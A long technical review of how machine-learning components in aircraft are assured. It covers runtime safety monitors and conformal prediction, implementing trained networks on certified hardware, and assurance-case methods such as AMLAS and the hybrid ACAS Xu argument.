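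The record is much weaker evidence of reliability. AFRL claims that the system can prevent 98 per cent of these accidents, but a dozen saves are too few to confirm that figure. Even if the system had faced 12 impending crashes and prevented them all, we could conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that it fails in fewer than about 22 per cent of such cases. The published counts also omit how often the system acted too late or pulled up for no reason.

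The record also comes from human pilots, who rarely fly towards the ground by mistake. A faulty network might do so far more often or in stranger ways. The monitor could still work, because it responds to the aircraft's path whether a pilot or a network chose it, but its use in fighters has not tested it against such frequent or strange errors.

### Errors that the aircraft's state does not reveal

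Auto GCAS is a state monitor that uses the aircraft's position and motion and the location of the ground. Engineers can write the limit as an equation, as in the example above, and verify the program by conventional means. Such a monitor also works against unforeseen errors because it does not have to determine why the aircraft is in danger.

A state monitor can detect only dangers that trusted sensors measure. If a runway finder places the runway 20 metres too far left, the aircraft may descend smoothly at a normal speed until its wheels touch the grass. The monitor could catch this error with a precise, independent position measurement, but an aircraft with that measurement could use it to land and would have much less need for the network. A rougher measurement is still useful because it would reveal if the network mistook a motorway half a kilometre away for the runway.

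To catch the remaining errors, researchers monitor the model's inputs, internal values or outputs. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts these monitors by what they detect and applies three of them, one after another, to a runway detector.

An operational design domain (ODD) monitor checks whether the aircraft is within the operating conditions for which the developer designed the model. In one experiment, the monitor uses position and attitude to check that the aircraft is inside the permitted approach cone. The rules are explicit, so developers can verify and certify this kind of monitor much like a state monitor. It cannot detect fog or a dirty lens, because neither changes the aircraft's position or attitude.

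An out-of-distribution monitor checks whether a picture resembles the training pictures. Dario and colleagues measure each picture's brightness, colour saturation, amount of detail and number of edges, and reject it if any value is extreme compared with the training set. If each check rejects 1 per cent of ordinary pictures and the checks are independent, the four together reject almost 4 per cent. With a camera that takes ten pictures a second, the monitor would reject about 24 of the 600 pictures in a one-minute approach, so the system can't switch to the backup at every rejection.

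A network may also find the runway in an unusually bright picture and miss it in an ordinary one, so a third kind of monitor looks for signs of error in the model itself. Dario and colleagues record the values near the network's output for detections that were correct in training, draw boxes around those values, and reject a new detection whose values fall outside. This targets errors more directly than looking for unfamiliar pictures, but the boxes come from data, so the developer has to estimate statistically how many errors the monitor misses.

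*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) adapts a consistency check from satellite navigation, where a receiver can use surplus signals to find one that is inconsistent with the rest. Here the surplus comes from the four corners of the runway, which give eight image coordinates, while the aircraft's position and attitude have only six unknowns. If the network misplaces one corner, no aircraft position and attitude will fit all four well, and the system can reject the answer. The check is much weaker if the network misplaces all four corners consistently, for example by marking the corners of a parallel taxiway.

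### What conformal prediction guarantees

Many networks report a confidence score with each answer, but the score can be high even when the answer is wrong. Conformal prediction replaces the score with a margin of error that has a statistical guarantee. The method works for any model without retraining.

Suppose a developer wants a margin that covers the network's error in 90 per cent of pictures. The developer runs the network on 99 new pictures with known answers, called the calibration set, and sorts the errors by size. The 90th smallest, say 12 pixels, becomes the margin. If the next picture comes from the same conditions, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when ranked with the other 99, so it has at least a 90 per cent chance of being 12 pixels or less.

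This argument requires the calibration pictures and the new picture to be exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. It holds even if the network is inaccurate, because a poor network gets a wide margin.

*Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) applies conformal prediction to two detectors that draw a box around the runway. The next step in a landing system crops the image to this box and looks for the runway's corners. The box should contain the whole runway, because the estimate of the aircraft's position becomes unreliable if fewer than three corners are visible.

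The ordinary boxes overlapped the runway well but often cut off its edges. On a common accuracy measure that requires only sufficient overlap, the detectors scored 97 and 98 out of 100. When the researchers also required the box to contain the whole runway, both scored about 1. The researchers then enlarged the boxes by conformal margins, which averaged 7 to 12 pixels per side, aiming to contain the whole runway at least 70 per cent of the time. The enlarged boxes did so in 73.9 to 77.1 per cent of cases, and the scores on the stricter measure rose to between 53 and 57.

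The guarantee held, but 70 per cent is a very low target for aviation. A much stricter target is possible in principle. Zouzou and colleagues divide the permitted error rate equally among the four sides of the box, so a target of one failure in 10,000 allows each side one in 40,000. That requires at least 39,999 calibration boxes. With exactly that many, the margin on each side would equal the largest error in the set for that side, so one very bad box could make the margin too large to be useful.

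The guarantee is also an average, so good results in daylight can hide poor ones at dusk. Calibration uses only boxes that the researchers could pair with a real runway, so the guarantee puts no limit on how often the detector misses the runway entirely.

The main weakness of conformal prediction as a monitor is its exchangeability assumption, which fails when flight conditions differ from those of the calibration set. Those are the conditions in which a warning matters most. A margin with a fixed number of pixels cannot give a warning, because it is the same for every picture. Conformal prediction is more useful for estimating how much error the rest of the system should allow for in familiar conditions.

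### How much a monitor improves the failure rate

Suppose a model fails once in 1,000 flight hours, and a monitor misses 1 per cent of its failures. If the misses are independent of the reason for the failure, the rate of undetected failures is

1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1 in 100,000 per hour

This meets the airliner target for major failure conditions. But a camera monitor receives the same pictures as the model, and its developer may have used the same training data. Suppose 10 per cent of the model's failures have a cause, such as low sun on a wet runway, that also prevents the monitor from detecting them. The monitor still misses 1 per cent of the others, so it misses 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.109 of all failures. The rate of undetected failures rises to about 1.1 in 10,000, about eleven times the earlier rate.

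Improving the monitor in other respects hardly helps. If it missed only 0.1 per cent of the other failures, the rate would still be about 1 in 10,000. To meet the target, the developer has to reduce the failures with a shared cause to well under 1 per cent, for instance by using a different kind of sensor.

Measuring the share of failures that the monitor misses also takes a lot of testing. By the 3/p rule, the monitor must catch 300 model failures without a miss to show with 95 per cent confidence that it misses no more than 1 per cent of failures. At one failure per 1,000 hours, this takes 300,000 hours, as long as testing the whole system against the target. Testers can produce failures faster by corrupting pictures, as Dario and colleagues do with blur, fog and noise at three levels of severity. The monitor's score then depends on how well the chosen corruptions represent the failures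 that occur in service.

For a catastrophic failure condition on an airliner, the same model would need a monitor that misses at most one failure in a million. Statistical evidence for an out-of-distribution detector falls far short of showing that. A state monitor can support a stronger claim if its sensors are good enough and can measure the danger, because its evidence comes from conventional development, analysis and proof.

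False alarms can also cause problems. Air Combat Command, the US Air Force command responsible for fighters, requires Auto GCAS to activate only when necessary to prevent a collision. A needless pull-up could ruin a mission, and pilots may switch off a system that often interrupts them. In a civil aircraft, switching to the backup needlessly can itself be dangerous.

Suppose the monitor in the example also raises one false alarm in 100 hours, and each switch to the backup has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a major failure. There will be about 11 switches in 1,000 hours, 10 of them needless. The switches alone will cause about 1.1 major failures per 100,000 hours. Together with the failures the monitor misses, the total is about twice the target, even without any shared cause. Making the monitor more sensitive would reduce the missed failures but increase the false alarms. Dario and colleagues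 therefore measure both how often a monitor accepts dangerous pictures and how often it rejects safe ones.

### When there is no safe backup

This method works only if there is something safe to switch to. An aeroplane has to keep flying until it lands, whereas a car can usually stop at the roadside. Dario and colleagues say that there is no straightforward alternative to neural networks for tasks such as interpreting camera pictures. A second network would be a poor backup because it would probably do badly on the same pictures.

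The usual reply is that the backup does not have to do the network's job. Nagarajan and colleagues allow it to perform less well than the network, as long as it keeps the aircraft safe wherever the network operates. The backup for a runway-finding network could abandon the landing and climb away, which an autopilot can do without seeing the runway. In a German design for a low-flying cargo drone, the backup ends the flight if the drone is about to leave its permitted area. The drone is lost, but it comes down where few people live. This approach would be no use on a passenger aircraft. ASTM also allows a person to be the backup, and one of its examples is a learning autopilot backed up by both an automatic system and the pilot.

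A less capable backup may only postpone the problem. Suppose the monitor rejects one approach in ten. If the rejections are independent, three in a row will happen once in 1,000 times. But if low sun caused the first rejection, the monitor will probably reject the next approach too, while the aircraft uses up fuel. The aircraft then needs a planned alternative, such as an airport with a conventional radio landing aid. Engineers call this planning contingency management.

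The FAA-sponsored final report of June 2026, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, assesses runtime assurance and contingency management together as ways of reducing the risk from trained models. It finds that engineers need better methods for managing the models' uncertainties, and it recommends more research on real-time monitoring and on how people and AI systems work together.

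Even climbing away stops working as a backup just before touchdown. If an aircraft is descending at 3 metres a second and pulls up at 2 metres per second squared after a 1-second delay, it loses about 5 metres before it starts to climb. If the monitor detects an error below that height, the wheels will touch the ground anyway. For the remaining two seconds or so, the backup could hold the last course that the monitor accepted, which may be good enough in calm air but not in a gusty crosswind.

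## Carrying the trained model onto certified hardware

A monitor tuned on a workstation protects an aircraft only if the network on board behaves like the one on the workstation. Test results and proofs also depend on this. But the aircraft runs a program derived from the trained model, on a different processor, and several tools used to produce that program can change what the network computes.

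*Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (Gauffriau, De Albuquerque Silva and Pagetti, 2023) describes the usual way to deploy a trained network. Developers train the network in a framework such as Keras or PyTorch and export it to a file. A deployment framework then reads the file and runs the network. During operation, it assigns parts of the work to different processors and may switch some multiplications to a less precise form that takes less computation. Developers get little information about these choices, which is acceptable for a phone but not for an aircraft.

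Exporting a model can change its output. Many camera networks use max pooling, which shrinks a picture by keeping only the largest value in each small window. If the windows don't fit the picture exactly, the framework pads the edges. Keras pads only the right and bottom edges, while PyTorch pads opposite edges equally. For a row of values 1, 5, 3 and windows of two, Keras compares 1 with 5 and 3 with padding, and keeps 5 and 3. PyTorch compares padding with 1 and 5 with 3, and keeps 1 and 5. The weights are identical, so comparing them would not reveal the error. Gauffriau and colleagues conclude that the only valid conversion adds the padding as an explicit extra step.

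### From one layer to C code

Take an invented layer with three inputs and two neurons. A neutral description of it needs two lines:

```
s = linear(x, w, b)
y = relu(s)
```

The first line multiplies the inputs *x* by the weights *w* and adds the constants *b*. The second replaces negative sums with zero. In C, the layer becomes:

```
for (i = 0; i < 2; i++) {
    sum = b[i];
    for (j = 0; j < 3; j++)
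        sum = sum + w[i][j] * x[j];
    y[i] = (sum > 0) ? sum : 0;
}
```

A DO-178C reviewer can trace every line of this code to the description. The inner loop implements "linear" and the last assignment implements "relu". The weights, however, remain untraceable.

The code also fixes the order of the additions, which the mathematics does not specify. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits, and a neuron has to add a constant of 100 and three products: 0.4, 0.4 and −100. Following the code's order, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, the second 0.4 is lost the same way, and adding −100 gives 0. If an accelerator adds the two small products first, it gets 0.8, then 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101, and adding −100 gives 1. The exact answer is 0.8.

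Real 32-bit arithmetic keeps about seven digits, so the differences are much smaller, but they can still change a decision when two scores are almost equal. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025) lists other causes that do not appear in the C code. Some processors can multiply and add in one step and round only once. On the three-digit computer, 1.23 × 1.23 − 1.51 gives 0 with two roundings and 0.0029 with one. Some processors also keep extra digits for intermediate values but lose them when the compiler moves those values to memory. A different compiler setting can therefore change the network's output.

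### Exact and approximate replication

Avionics developers normally verify a program on its target equipment, or justify why results obtained elsewhere apply. For trained models, the justification is semantic preservation. Gauffriau and colleagues took the draft industry standard to mean that the installed model must reproduce the trained one exactly. Valot and colleagues, of Airbus Helicopters and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, proposed a looser definition, under which the installed model must implement an unambiguous description of the trained one and still meet every requirement the trained one met.

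This description links the two halves of the W-shaped process. It contains the operations, their connections and the frozen weights, but nothing about training. Valot and colleagues distinguish four levels of detail, each including the previous ones.

| Level | What the description specifies |
|---|---|
| SL0 | The mathematical functions |
| SL1 | The number format, and what happens when a result does not fit (such as 127 + 1 in 8-bit integers) |
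| SL2 | The order of every addition and multiplication, and the approximations used for functions such as exponentials |
| SL3 | The registers, memory and arithmetic units used, and the rounding rule |

They use ONNX, the most widely supported file format, although it lacks some details even at SL0 and does not fully meet SL1. A working group is writing a stricter version for safety-related uses. Gauffriau and colleagues had chosen another format, NNEF, because its definition is more complete and its files are human-readable. NNEF does not formally define when each operation may run, so they added Petri nets, diagrams that show which results an operation has to wait for. They used these to show that a network divided among several processors behaves like the undivided one.

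Exact replication means the installed model gives the same output as the trained one, bit for bit, so all the earlier evidence about outputs still applies without further argument. But the developer has to reconstruct the arithmetic of one version of a training framework, and these frameworks change regularly. Valot and colleagues report that exact replication proved costly in an earlier study of ACAS Xu.

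Approximate replication lets the installed model's outputs differ from the trained model's by a set margin. Suppose the requirement permits a largest error of 1.0, and the trained model's largest error in testing is 0.55. The installed model still meets the requirement if its outputs never differ from the trained model's by more than 0.45. Margins for other performance measures take more algebra to work out, and the strictest measure sets the margin. One team checks against the right answers that the trained model beats the requirement by enough to leave this margin, and another checks that the installed model stays within it. The second check can use any number of inputs because they don't need labels.

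Valot and colleagues tried this on two helicopter models, one that estimates the aircraft's weight and another that estimates the loads on it. They calculated margins of 0.008 and 0.015. When the models ran on an embedded processor board with 32-bit arithmetic, their outputs differed from those of the trained models by at most 0.0000007.

The published margins seem too generous. The calculation uses the trained model's average error, in which overestimates and underestimates cancel, but an installed model could deviate from the trained one in whichever direction makes each error larger. Using the average size of the errors instead gives margins of about 0.003 for both models, and the 32-bit versions still pass easily.

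A more serious limitation is that the researchers checked the differences only on the test inputs, 4,288 for one model and 2,000 for the other, and left proving the margin to future work. A numerical margin also doesn't suit a Safety Net, which needs the same advisory at every table entry.

### ACETONE and the longest possible run

An answer that arrives too late can be as harmful as a wrong one, so avionics developers also need the worst-case execution time, an upper bound on how long the program can take. Measurements show only the longest run observed. A static analysis tool instead calculates the bound from the machine code and a model of the processor, adding up the time along the slowest path. If one pass through the inner loop above takes at most 20 cycles, its six passes take at most 120. Networks suit this analysis because the number of passes does not depend on the input.

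Deployment frameworks are not well suited to certified hardware because they make decisions as they run. *ACETONE* (De Albuquerque Silva, Carle and colleagues, 2022) therefore presents a generator that turns a description of a trained network into plain C code. The generator writes the layers in a fixed order and assigns their memory in advance. The code is meant to preserve the model's semantics, be traceable, and allow analysis with the timing tool OTAWA.

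De Albuquerque Silva's early results, in *Automatic predictable C code generation of machine learning models for avionics systems*, bounded the execution time of two ACAS Xu networks at 29 million and 137 million cycles. On a processor that runs 100 million cycles a second, these would take 0.3 and 1.4 seconds, so only the first would meet ACAS X's one-second limit. The number format matters too. *Designing Neural Networks for Real-Time Systems* (2020) reports that floating-point arithmetic made timing too hard to predict to guarantee that a model car would meet its deadline of one command every 100 milliseconds.

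Larger networks need more computing power, and the obvious source is the four-core processors that aviation is starting to adopt. In *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures*, Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues (2026) extended the generator to divide a network's layers among cores on a schedule fixed in advance. They tested it on an image classifier based on GoogLeNet.

| | One core | Four cores |
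|---|---|---|
| Worst-case bound, whole network | 29.0 billion cycles | 26.8 billion cycles |
| Worst-case bound, part with parallel branches | 4.8 billion | 2.6 billion |
| Measured, whole network | 2.42 billion | 2.22 billion |

Four cores reduced the bound by only 8 per cent, because two layers that must run one after the other account for more than 80 per cent of the work. The researchers also report an 8 per cent gain in the measurements, although their times for individual layers add up to a gain of about 4 per cent. The bounds and the measurements are for different processors, since OTAWA does not support the one on the test board, so comparing them doesn't show how cautious the bounds are. At a billion cycles a second, the measured version would take more than two seconds per picture. A runway finder processing ten pictures a second would need to be over 20 times faster.

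The cores also delayed each other by using the same memory. Reading the input took more than three times as long when all four cores did it at once. The researchers did not analyse this interference and assumed that a safety margin added to each bound would cover it.

### Graphics processors and DO-254

Most developers outside aviation run large networks on graphics processors, which perform thousands of multiplications at once. A scheduler inside the chip decides when each operation runs, and manufacturers usually do not publish its rules. Without them, an analyst cannot identify the slowest path. In many embedded systems, the graphics processor also shares memory with the main processor, so other programs can slow the network down.

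The manufacturers' software libraries are another obstacle because they provide little information about the order of calculation. Gauffriau and colleagues say that programmers would find it hard, if not impossible, to match the libraries' speed with their own code. They nevertheless outlined an implementation for an NVIDIA Xavier and believe that, with some effort, the software could comply with DO-178C.

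The chip would need its own assurance evidence even if the software were compliant. An avionics company can produce the requirements, design records and verification results that DO-254 calls for when it designs the circuit itself. For a purchased graphics processor, the company depends on the manufacturer's documents and on experience with the same chip in service, but manufacturers replace their designs every few years.

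### An open accelerator

One alternative is to build the accelerator on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits the buyer configures. Aviation already uses such chips. The network is then split into two items, a program covered by DO-178C and a circuit design covered by DO-254.

*Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (Faure-Gignoux, Delmas and colleagues, 2025) uses a published design called the VTA. In about one clock cycle, the VTA multiplies 16 inputs by a 16 × 16 block of weights, a total of 256 multiplications. Inputs and weights are 8-bit integers, and the running totals are 32-bit integers. Anyone can inspect the circuit, but its original compiler transformed networks in so many ways that the result was hard to trace.

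A new compiler works in simple steps and saves the result of each. For example, if the circuit worked in 2 × 2 blocks, the compiler would pad a 3 × 3 matrix with zeros to 4 × 4, cut it into four blocks and write these to a file in a fixed order. A reviewer can compare each file with the previous one.

The researchers tested the compiler on LeNet-5, a small network that reads handwritten digits in 32 × 32 pixel images. The outputs matched the reference bit for bit. The calculation took 6,358 cycles, or 9.8 microseconds at an assumed 650 million cycles a second. For the multiplications alone, they estimate that an ordinary processor core would need about 16 times as many cycles. All these results come from simulators, and the timing excludes moving data to and from the chip's main memory, which can take longer than the arithmetic in a large network.

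In 2025, the researchers still had to connect the layers by hand. Faure-Gignoux, Delmas and colleagues (2026) automate this step in *Compilation and Execution of an Embeddable YOLO-NAS on the VTA* and handle layers too large for the accelerator's own memory. Their example is a modern object detector. They also note that Daedalean runs its networks on an accelerator inspired by the VTA.

### Quantisation and pruning

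The VTA can run only quantised networks, whose numbers are integers. Suppose all the weights lie between −1 and 1, and the integers run from −127 to 127. A weight of 0.337 becomes 0.337 × 127 ≈ 42.8, which rounds to 43 and represents 43 ÷ 127 ≈ 0.3386. Each of these integers fits in 8 bits, a quarter of the memory of a 32-bit number.

Quantisation makes exact replication easier, because integer sums do not depend on the order of addition unless the total overflows. The product of two 8-bit integers is at most 16,384, so a 32-bit total can hold the sum of about 131,000 products. Quantisation also increases the difference from the original model, as Valot and colleagues found when they ran both helicopter models in other number formats on a server.

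| Format | Weight model, largest difference | Loads model, largest difference |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit floating point | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| 16-bit integer | 0.0004 | 0.002 |
| 14-bit integer | 0.002 | 0.01 |
| 12-bit integer | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 10-bit integer | 0.03 | 0.1 |

With margins of about 0.003, both models pass with 16-bit integers and fail with 12-bit integers. The tests did not include the 8-bit integers that the VTA used in 2025, which would presumably do worse. The result does not rule out 8-bit networks in general, because classifiers may tolerate coarser numbers than models that estimate a quantity, and developers can train a network with rounding already in place.

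Pruning removes weights that contribute little, and developers usually train the network further to recover the lost accuracy. Pruning reduces execution time only if the program skips the removed weights. Skipping scattered weights makes memory access irregular, so developers who need a tight bound on execution time will probably prefer to remove whole neurons.

Both methods change the function that the earlier evidence was about.

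| Evidence | After rounding the weights | After pruning and retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements and data sets | Still valid | Still valid |
| Test results | Valid if the outputs stay within the margin | Repeat |
| Mathematical proofs | Repeat, unless a proven limit on the change fits within the proof's own margin | Repeat |
| Exhaustive check and table of corrections | Repeat | Repeat |
| Monitor settings based on the network's internal values | Recalibrate | Recalibrate |
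| Worst-case execution time | Repeat | Repeat |

A developer can avoid most of this repetition by quantising and pruning first and treating the smaller network as the trained model from then on. In that case, the developer should compare candidate formats on the validation set.

### Qualifying the tools

Exporters, code generators and timing analysers can all contain mistakes. A tool doesn't need to be qualified if the developer checks its output by other means. If the tool replaces or reduces that checking, the developer has to qualify it under DO-330, a companion to DO-178C. DO-330 has five tool qualification levels (TQLs), and TQL-1 is the strictest. The level depends on what the tool could do wrong and on the software's assurance level.

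| Use of the tool | Example | For level A software | For level C software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its output becomes part of the airborne software | Code generator | TQL-1 | TQL-3 |
| It verifies something, and its result also justifies omitting other work | Prover whose results replace some reviews or tests | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| It only automates a check | Timing analyser | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

For TQL-5, the developer mainly has to show that the tool does what its users need. TQL-1 requires evidence comparable to that for level A software, including evidence of how the tool's makers developed it. That is hardly realistic for PyTorch, which is one more reason to follow EASA's preference and check the finished model instead.

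Errors in the exporter are harder to rule out. Valot and colleagues warn that unless the converter is qualified or has enough service experience, or the model is reviewed before and after conversion, it is unclear whether the two versions are equivalent. Comparing their outputs helps, but only for the inputs tested. For a small network, a person can review the structure line by line and a simple program can compare the weights.

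### What is new work and what has run

Once the description exists, much of the remaining work is familiar to avionics companies, which already develop C code under DO-178C and circuits under DO-254, calculate execution times and qualify tools. The description, the conversion from the training framework and the margin for differences require new work. The conversion can require manual work. Valot and colleagues had to adjust every exported model before a code generator would accept it. No generator they considered supported the weight model's main type of layer, so they rebuilt that model by hand in SCADE, an established avionics design tool.

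The helicopter models went furthest through this process. They were converted to C code and run on an embedded board, and the difference from the trained models was measured. The loads model has only three layers. The GoogLeNet-style classifier also ran on a real board, but much too slowly for a landing camera. The 9.8-microsecond figure for LeNet-5, which has about 62,000 parameters, comes only from simulation.

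## Combining the evidence in an assurance case

By the time a trained model runs on its avionics computer, its developer may have coverage reports, test results, proofs, a monitor and a comparison of the installed model with the trained one. These cover different parts of the problem, and an authority still has to judge whether together they justify accepting the function as safe enough. In an assurance case, the developer writes down the argument that they do.

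A claim is a statement about the system that could turn out to be false. The argument explains why the claim follows from smaller claims, which are broken down in turn until each is supported by evidence such as a test report. Assumptions are statements the developer relies on without supporting them, written down so that a reviewer can dispute them. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) uses the Goal Structuring Notation, a common way of drawing these elements and the links between them. It lists nuclear energy, medical devices and air traffic control among the fields where standards or regulations require safety cases, which are assurance cases about safety.

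### An argument for one warning

The no-entry-sign alert that Pai analysed serves as an example. The top claim is that the system fails to warn of a sign on fewer than 2 in 10,000 taxi operations. The supporting claims and evidence are invented for this example, and they assume a network small enough for a solver to handle.

| Claim | Evidence | If the evidence is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A. In its operating conditions, the system misses fewer than 2 signs in 10,000 | 15,000 independent test encounters without a miss | There is no miss rate to compare with the target |
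| B. The test encounters are representative of service | Coverage report, checked against airport records | The miss rate may hold only for the test airports |
| C. Camera noise up to a stated level does not hide a sign that the network found in the tests | Proofs for small changes to each test picture | An ageing camera may cause more misses than the test camera |
| D. Outside those conditions, the crew know that the alert is unavailable | Tests of a monitor for speed, light and a blocked lens | Pilots may trust a silent system at night |
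| E. The installed program detects the same signs as the tested one | Comparison of their outputs | The tests and proofs may not apply to the aircraft |

The argument divides all taxi operations into those inside the operating conditions and those outside them. Inside those conditions, A supplies the miss rate, and B, C and E justify applying it to the aircraft in service. Outside them, D means the crew will not rely on the alert.

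If the team removes the monitor, D has no support, and a million more test encounters inside the operating conditions would not provide any. The proofs cannot replace the tests, because each proof starts from a picture that the network gets right. Without the proofs, the miss rate still holds, but only for cameras about as noisy as the ones in the tests. If the solver succeeds on only two thirds of the pictures, the team has to weaken C accordingly.

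The case also assumes that pilots keep looking for signs themselves, which is why the failure condition is only minor. If pilots came to depend on the alert, the target would be too lenient even if every claim in the table were true.

### AMLAS

Developers who write such an argument from scratch can easily leave out a claim. The University of York therefore offers a method called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), which combines a six-stage process with argument patterns that developers fill in with the details of their product. The stages cover the scope of the case, the model's safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment.

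Paterson and colleagues demonstrate the method on a car that must recognise stop signs. In the first stage, they derive three requirements from what the car needs to stop safely. The detector must find a sign in 95 per cent of the frames taken within 80 metres of it, report a non-existent sign in fewer than 1 per cent of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

The second stage replaces these three safety requirements with one that developers can measure easily, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score combines missed signs, false detections and position errors, so a detector could reach 0.90 and still miss too many signs. The pattern has a separate claim for this replacement, which the developer has to support with expert review or simulation. A reviewer can therefore find the replacement and challenge it.

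The detector must also reach 0.90 in varying rain, fog, glare, light, obstruction and damage to the sign. The levels listed for these six features allow 1,728 combinations, and the data must include every one that can occur. In the example, the pictures came from Germany but the car will drive in Britain, so the team removed the irrelevant signs. They also found too few pictures of heavy rain and added synthetic ones.

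People outside the development team collect another data set for verification, which the developers do not see. Test results and proofs support separate branches of the argument. The proof branch needs its own justification that the proved property reflects the safety requirement, which is hard to give for proofs about small pixel changes.

AMLAS is mainly for models trained offline with supervised learning. It assumes that a separate system-safety process, which in aviation is the failure-condition assessment, has found the right requirements. The University of York has a companion method, SACE, for the whole system.

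### The Overarching Properties

The FAA began work on a more radical alternative to lists of objectives in 2016. According to the *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, the aim was a minimum set of properties such that a product with all of them can be certified. There are three:

- Intent: the defined behaviour is correct and complete with respect to the desired behaviour.
- Correctness: the implementation is correct with respect to the defined behaviour, under foreseeable operating conditions.
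- Innocuity: any part of the implementation that the defined behaviour does not require has no unacceptable impact.

According to the white paper, these are too abstract to be a complete means of compliance, so applicants have to refine them. Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) attempt this in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, an FAA-sponsored study by three General Electric companies. They had already tried the approach on a level D function. For a harder trial, they imagined a system that keeps an aircraft on the runway centreline after touchdown, and assumed level A because a steering failure could be catastrophic.

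The design has three cameras, each with its own network. Each network receives a picture reduced to 8 × 16 brightness values and estimates the aircraft's heading and distance from the centreline. The flight management system combines the three networks' estimates and commands the autopilot.

For Intent, the developer must show that the requirements and training data reflect what the users want. For Correctness, the developer must show that the network and its installed version meet the requirements on a data set kept separate from development. Innocuity is the most difficult, because nobody can identify the parts of a network that the requirements do not need. Paul and colleagues instead require the developer to identify every way in which the component could contribute to an unacceptable effect, and to address each one with a requirement on the component or on the equipment that uses its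 output.

Paul and colleagues count an ordinary wrong answer to an unfamiliar image as a failure condition, even though some are expected from any network. Since the network cannot detect such an answer, the flight management system must announce a failure when all three estimates disagree for ten consecutive cycles. This protects poorly if the three cameras feed copies of one network. The network in the study has an error score four to six times worse at night than in other conditions, and three copies could easily agree on a wrong position in the dark. The paper presents the redundancy only as a simple illustration.

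The Innocuity argument depends on a complete list of failure conditions, and completeness is hard to prove. The training images come from one simulated runway and only the right-wing camera, although the design also has cameras on the nose and left wing. The Overarching Properties show where evidence belongs in the argument, but they do not prescribe how a developer should show that any premise holds. Other methods have to answer the open questions, including how to test whether data are representative, how to give a network a failure probability and how to detect its failures in flight.

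### The argument for the hybrid ACAS Xu controller

The most detailed published aviation example is in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, which describes an assurance case for the collision-avoidance network with a table of corrections. The case has 120 elements and follows the system standard ARP4754A. It aims to show that the implementation is complete and correct with respect to the system and safety requirements, and to give confidence that the team worked with enough discipline to limit development errors. The notation includes "backing", a reason to trust a step of the argument, and "defeaters", reasons why a conclusion might be false despite the evidence. The researchers published three parts of the case.

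In the first part, they claim that the requirements are properly defined. The network and the stored corrections must both match the decision table, and the switch between them must choose correctly. They mention performance requirements but do not develop them.

The second part is the claim that the developers have identified and dealt with every situation in which the network is not robust. The evidence is the box-by-box proofs and the stored corrections. This is the strongest part of the case, because the proofs cover every point in a box and the design provides a remedy wherever a proof fails.

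The third part is about whether the system does its job in operation. Authorities have already recognised the standardised table, so a system that matches it should be acceptable. The researchers attach a defeater to this reasoning, which is that matching standardised data may not be enough when nobody can trace the network's behaviour. They respond with the simulation tests against the original table, but report no results from them.

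The case has large gaps. The proofs cover only aircraft flying at the same altitude, at speeds of 438 and 414 feet per second, which the researchers say is usually the worst case. They planned to complete the evidence with simulation, an analysis of whole encounters, and an implementation on an embedded board.

Other work suggests that analyzing whole encounters will be difficult. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) examined ACAS Xu networks together with the aircraft's motion and obtained some guarantees, but not a complete proof of safety. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) found encounters in which the early networks led to a near mid-air collision. Many involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder, which the two fixed speeds do not represent. A proof succeeded after 32 minutes and 3.7 million cases when the aircraft's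 own speed was limited to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second and the inputs were rounded. Limiting the intruder to low speeds instead still left unsafe encounters.

Those networks had no table of corrections, so the results do not refute the hybrid design, but they show why its developers need evidence about whole encounters as well as single advisories.

Gabreau and colleagues later rearranged the argument to follow the draft industry standard. They warn that the new version is their own free interpretation and that parts may have to change when the standard is published. According to Christensen and colleagues, the new version still depends on exact agreement with the table.

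### A review of 217 papers

The hybrid controller combines proof with a design that limits the effect of errors, and a broad survey also supports combining methods. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) is a systematic review, which means the literature was searched and papers were selected by rules fixed in advance. It covers 217 papers from 2015 to 2020, sorted into six themes: robustness, uncertainty, explainability, verification, safe reinforcement learning and direct certification.

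According to Christensen and colleagues, the review concludes that no single method is sufficient at every level of criticality. Formal verification, runtime monitoring and architectural limits each address only some of the certification objectives. The review covers safety-critical systems in general, and its papers predate much of the aviation work done since 2021. Such a survey can show what individual methods leave out, but it does not test whether a particular combination would satisfy a certification authority.

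### Persuasion, confidence and the missing yardstick

Paul and colleagues describe an argument as an attempt to convince others to believe a claim. This is a problem when a manufacturer is seeking approval, because the easiest way to write a convincing case is to look only for supporting evidence. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) offers templates for defeaters as a remedy, along with templates for safety monitors and machine learning components. In the no-entry-sign example, a defeater for claim B might be that most test encounters come from two airports. The developer then has to rebut it, collect more data or narrow the claim. Defeaters help only if someone has an incentive to find the damaging ones, so an independent reviewer should probably write some of them.

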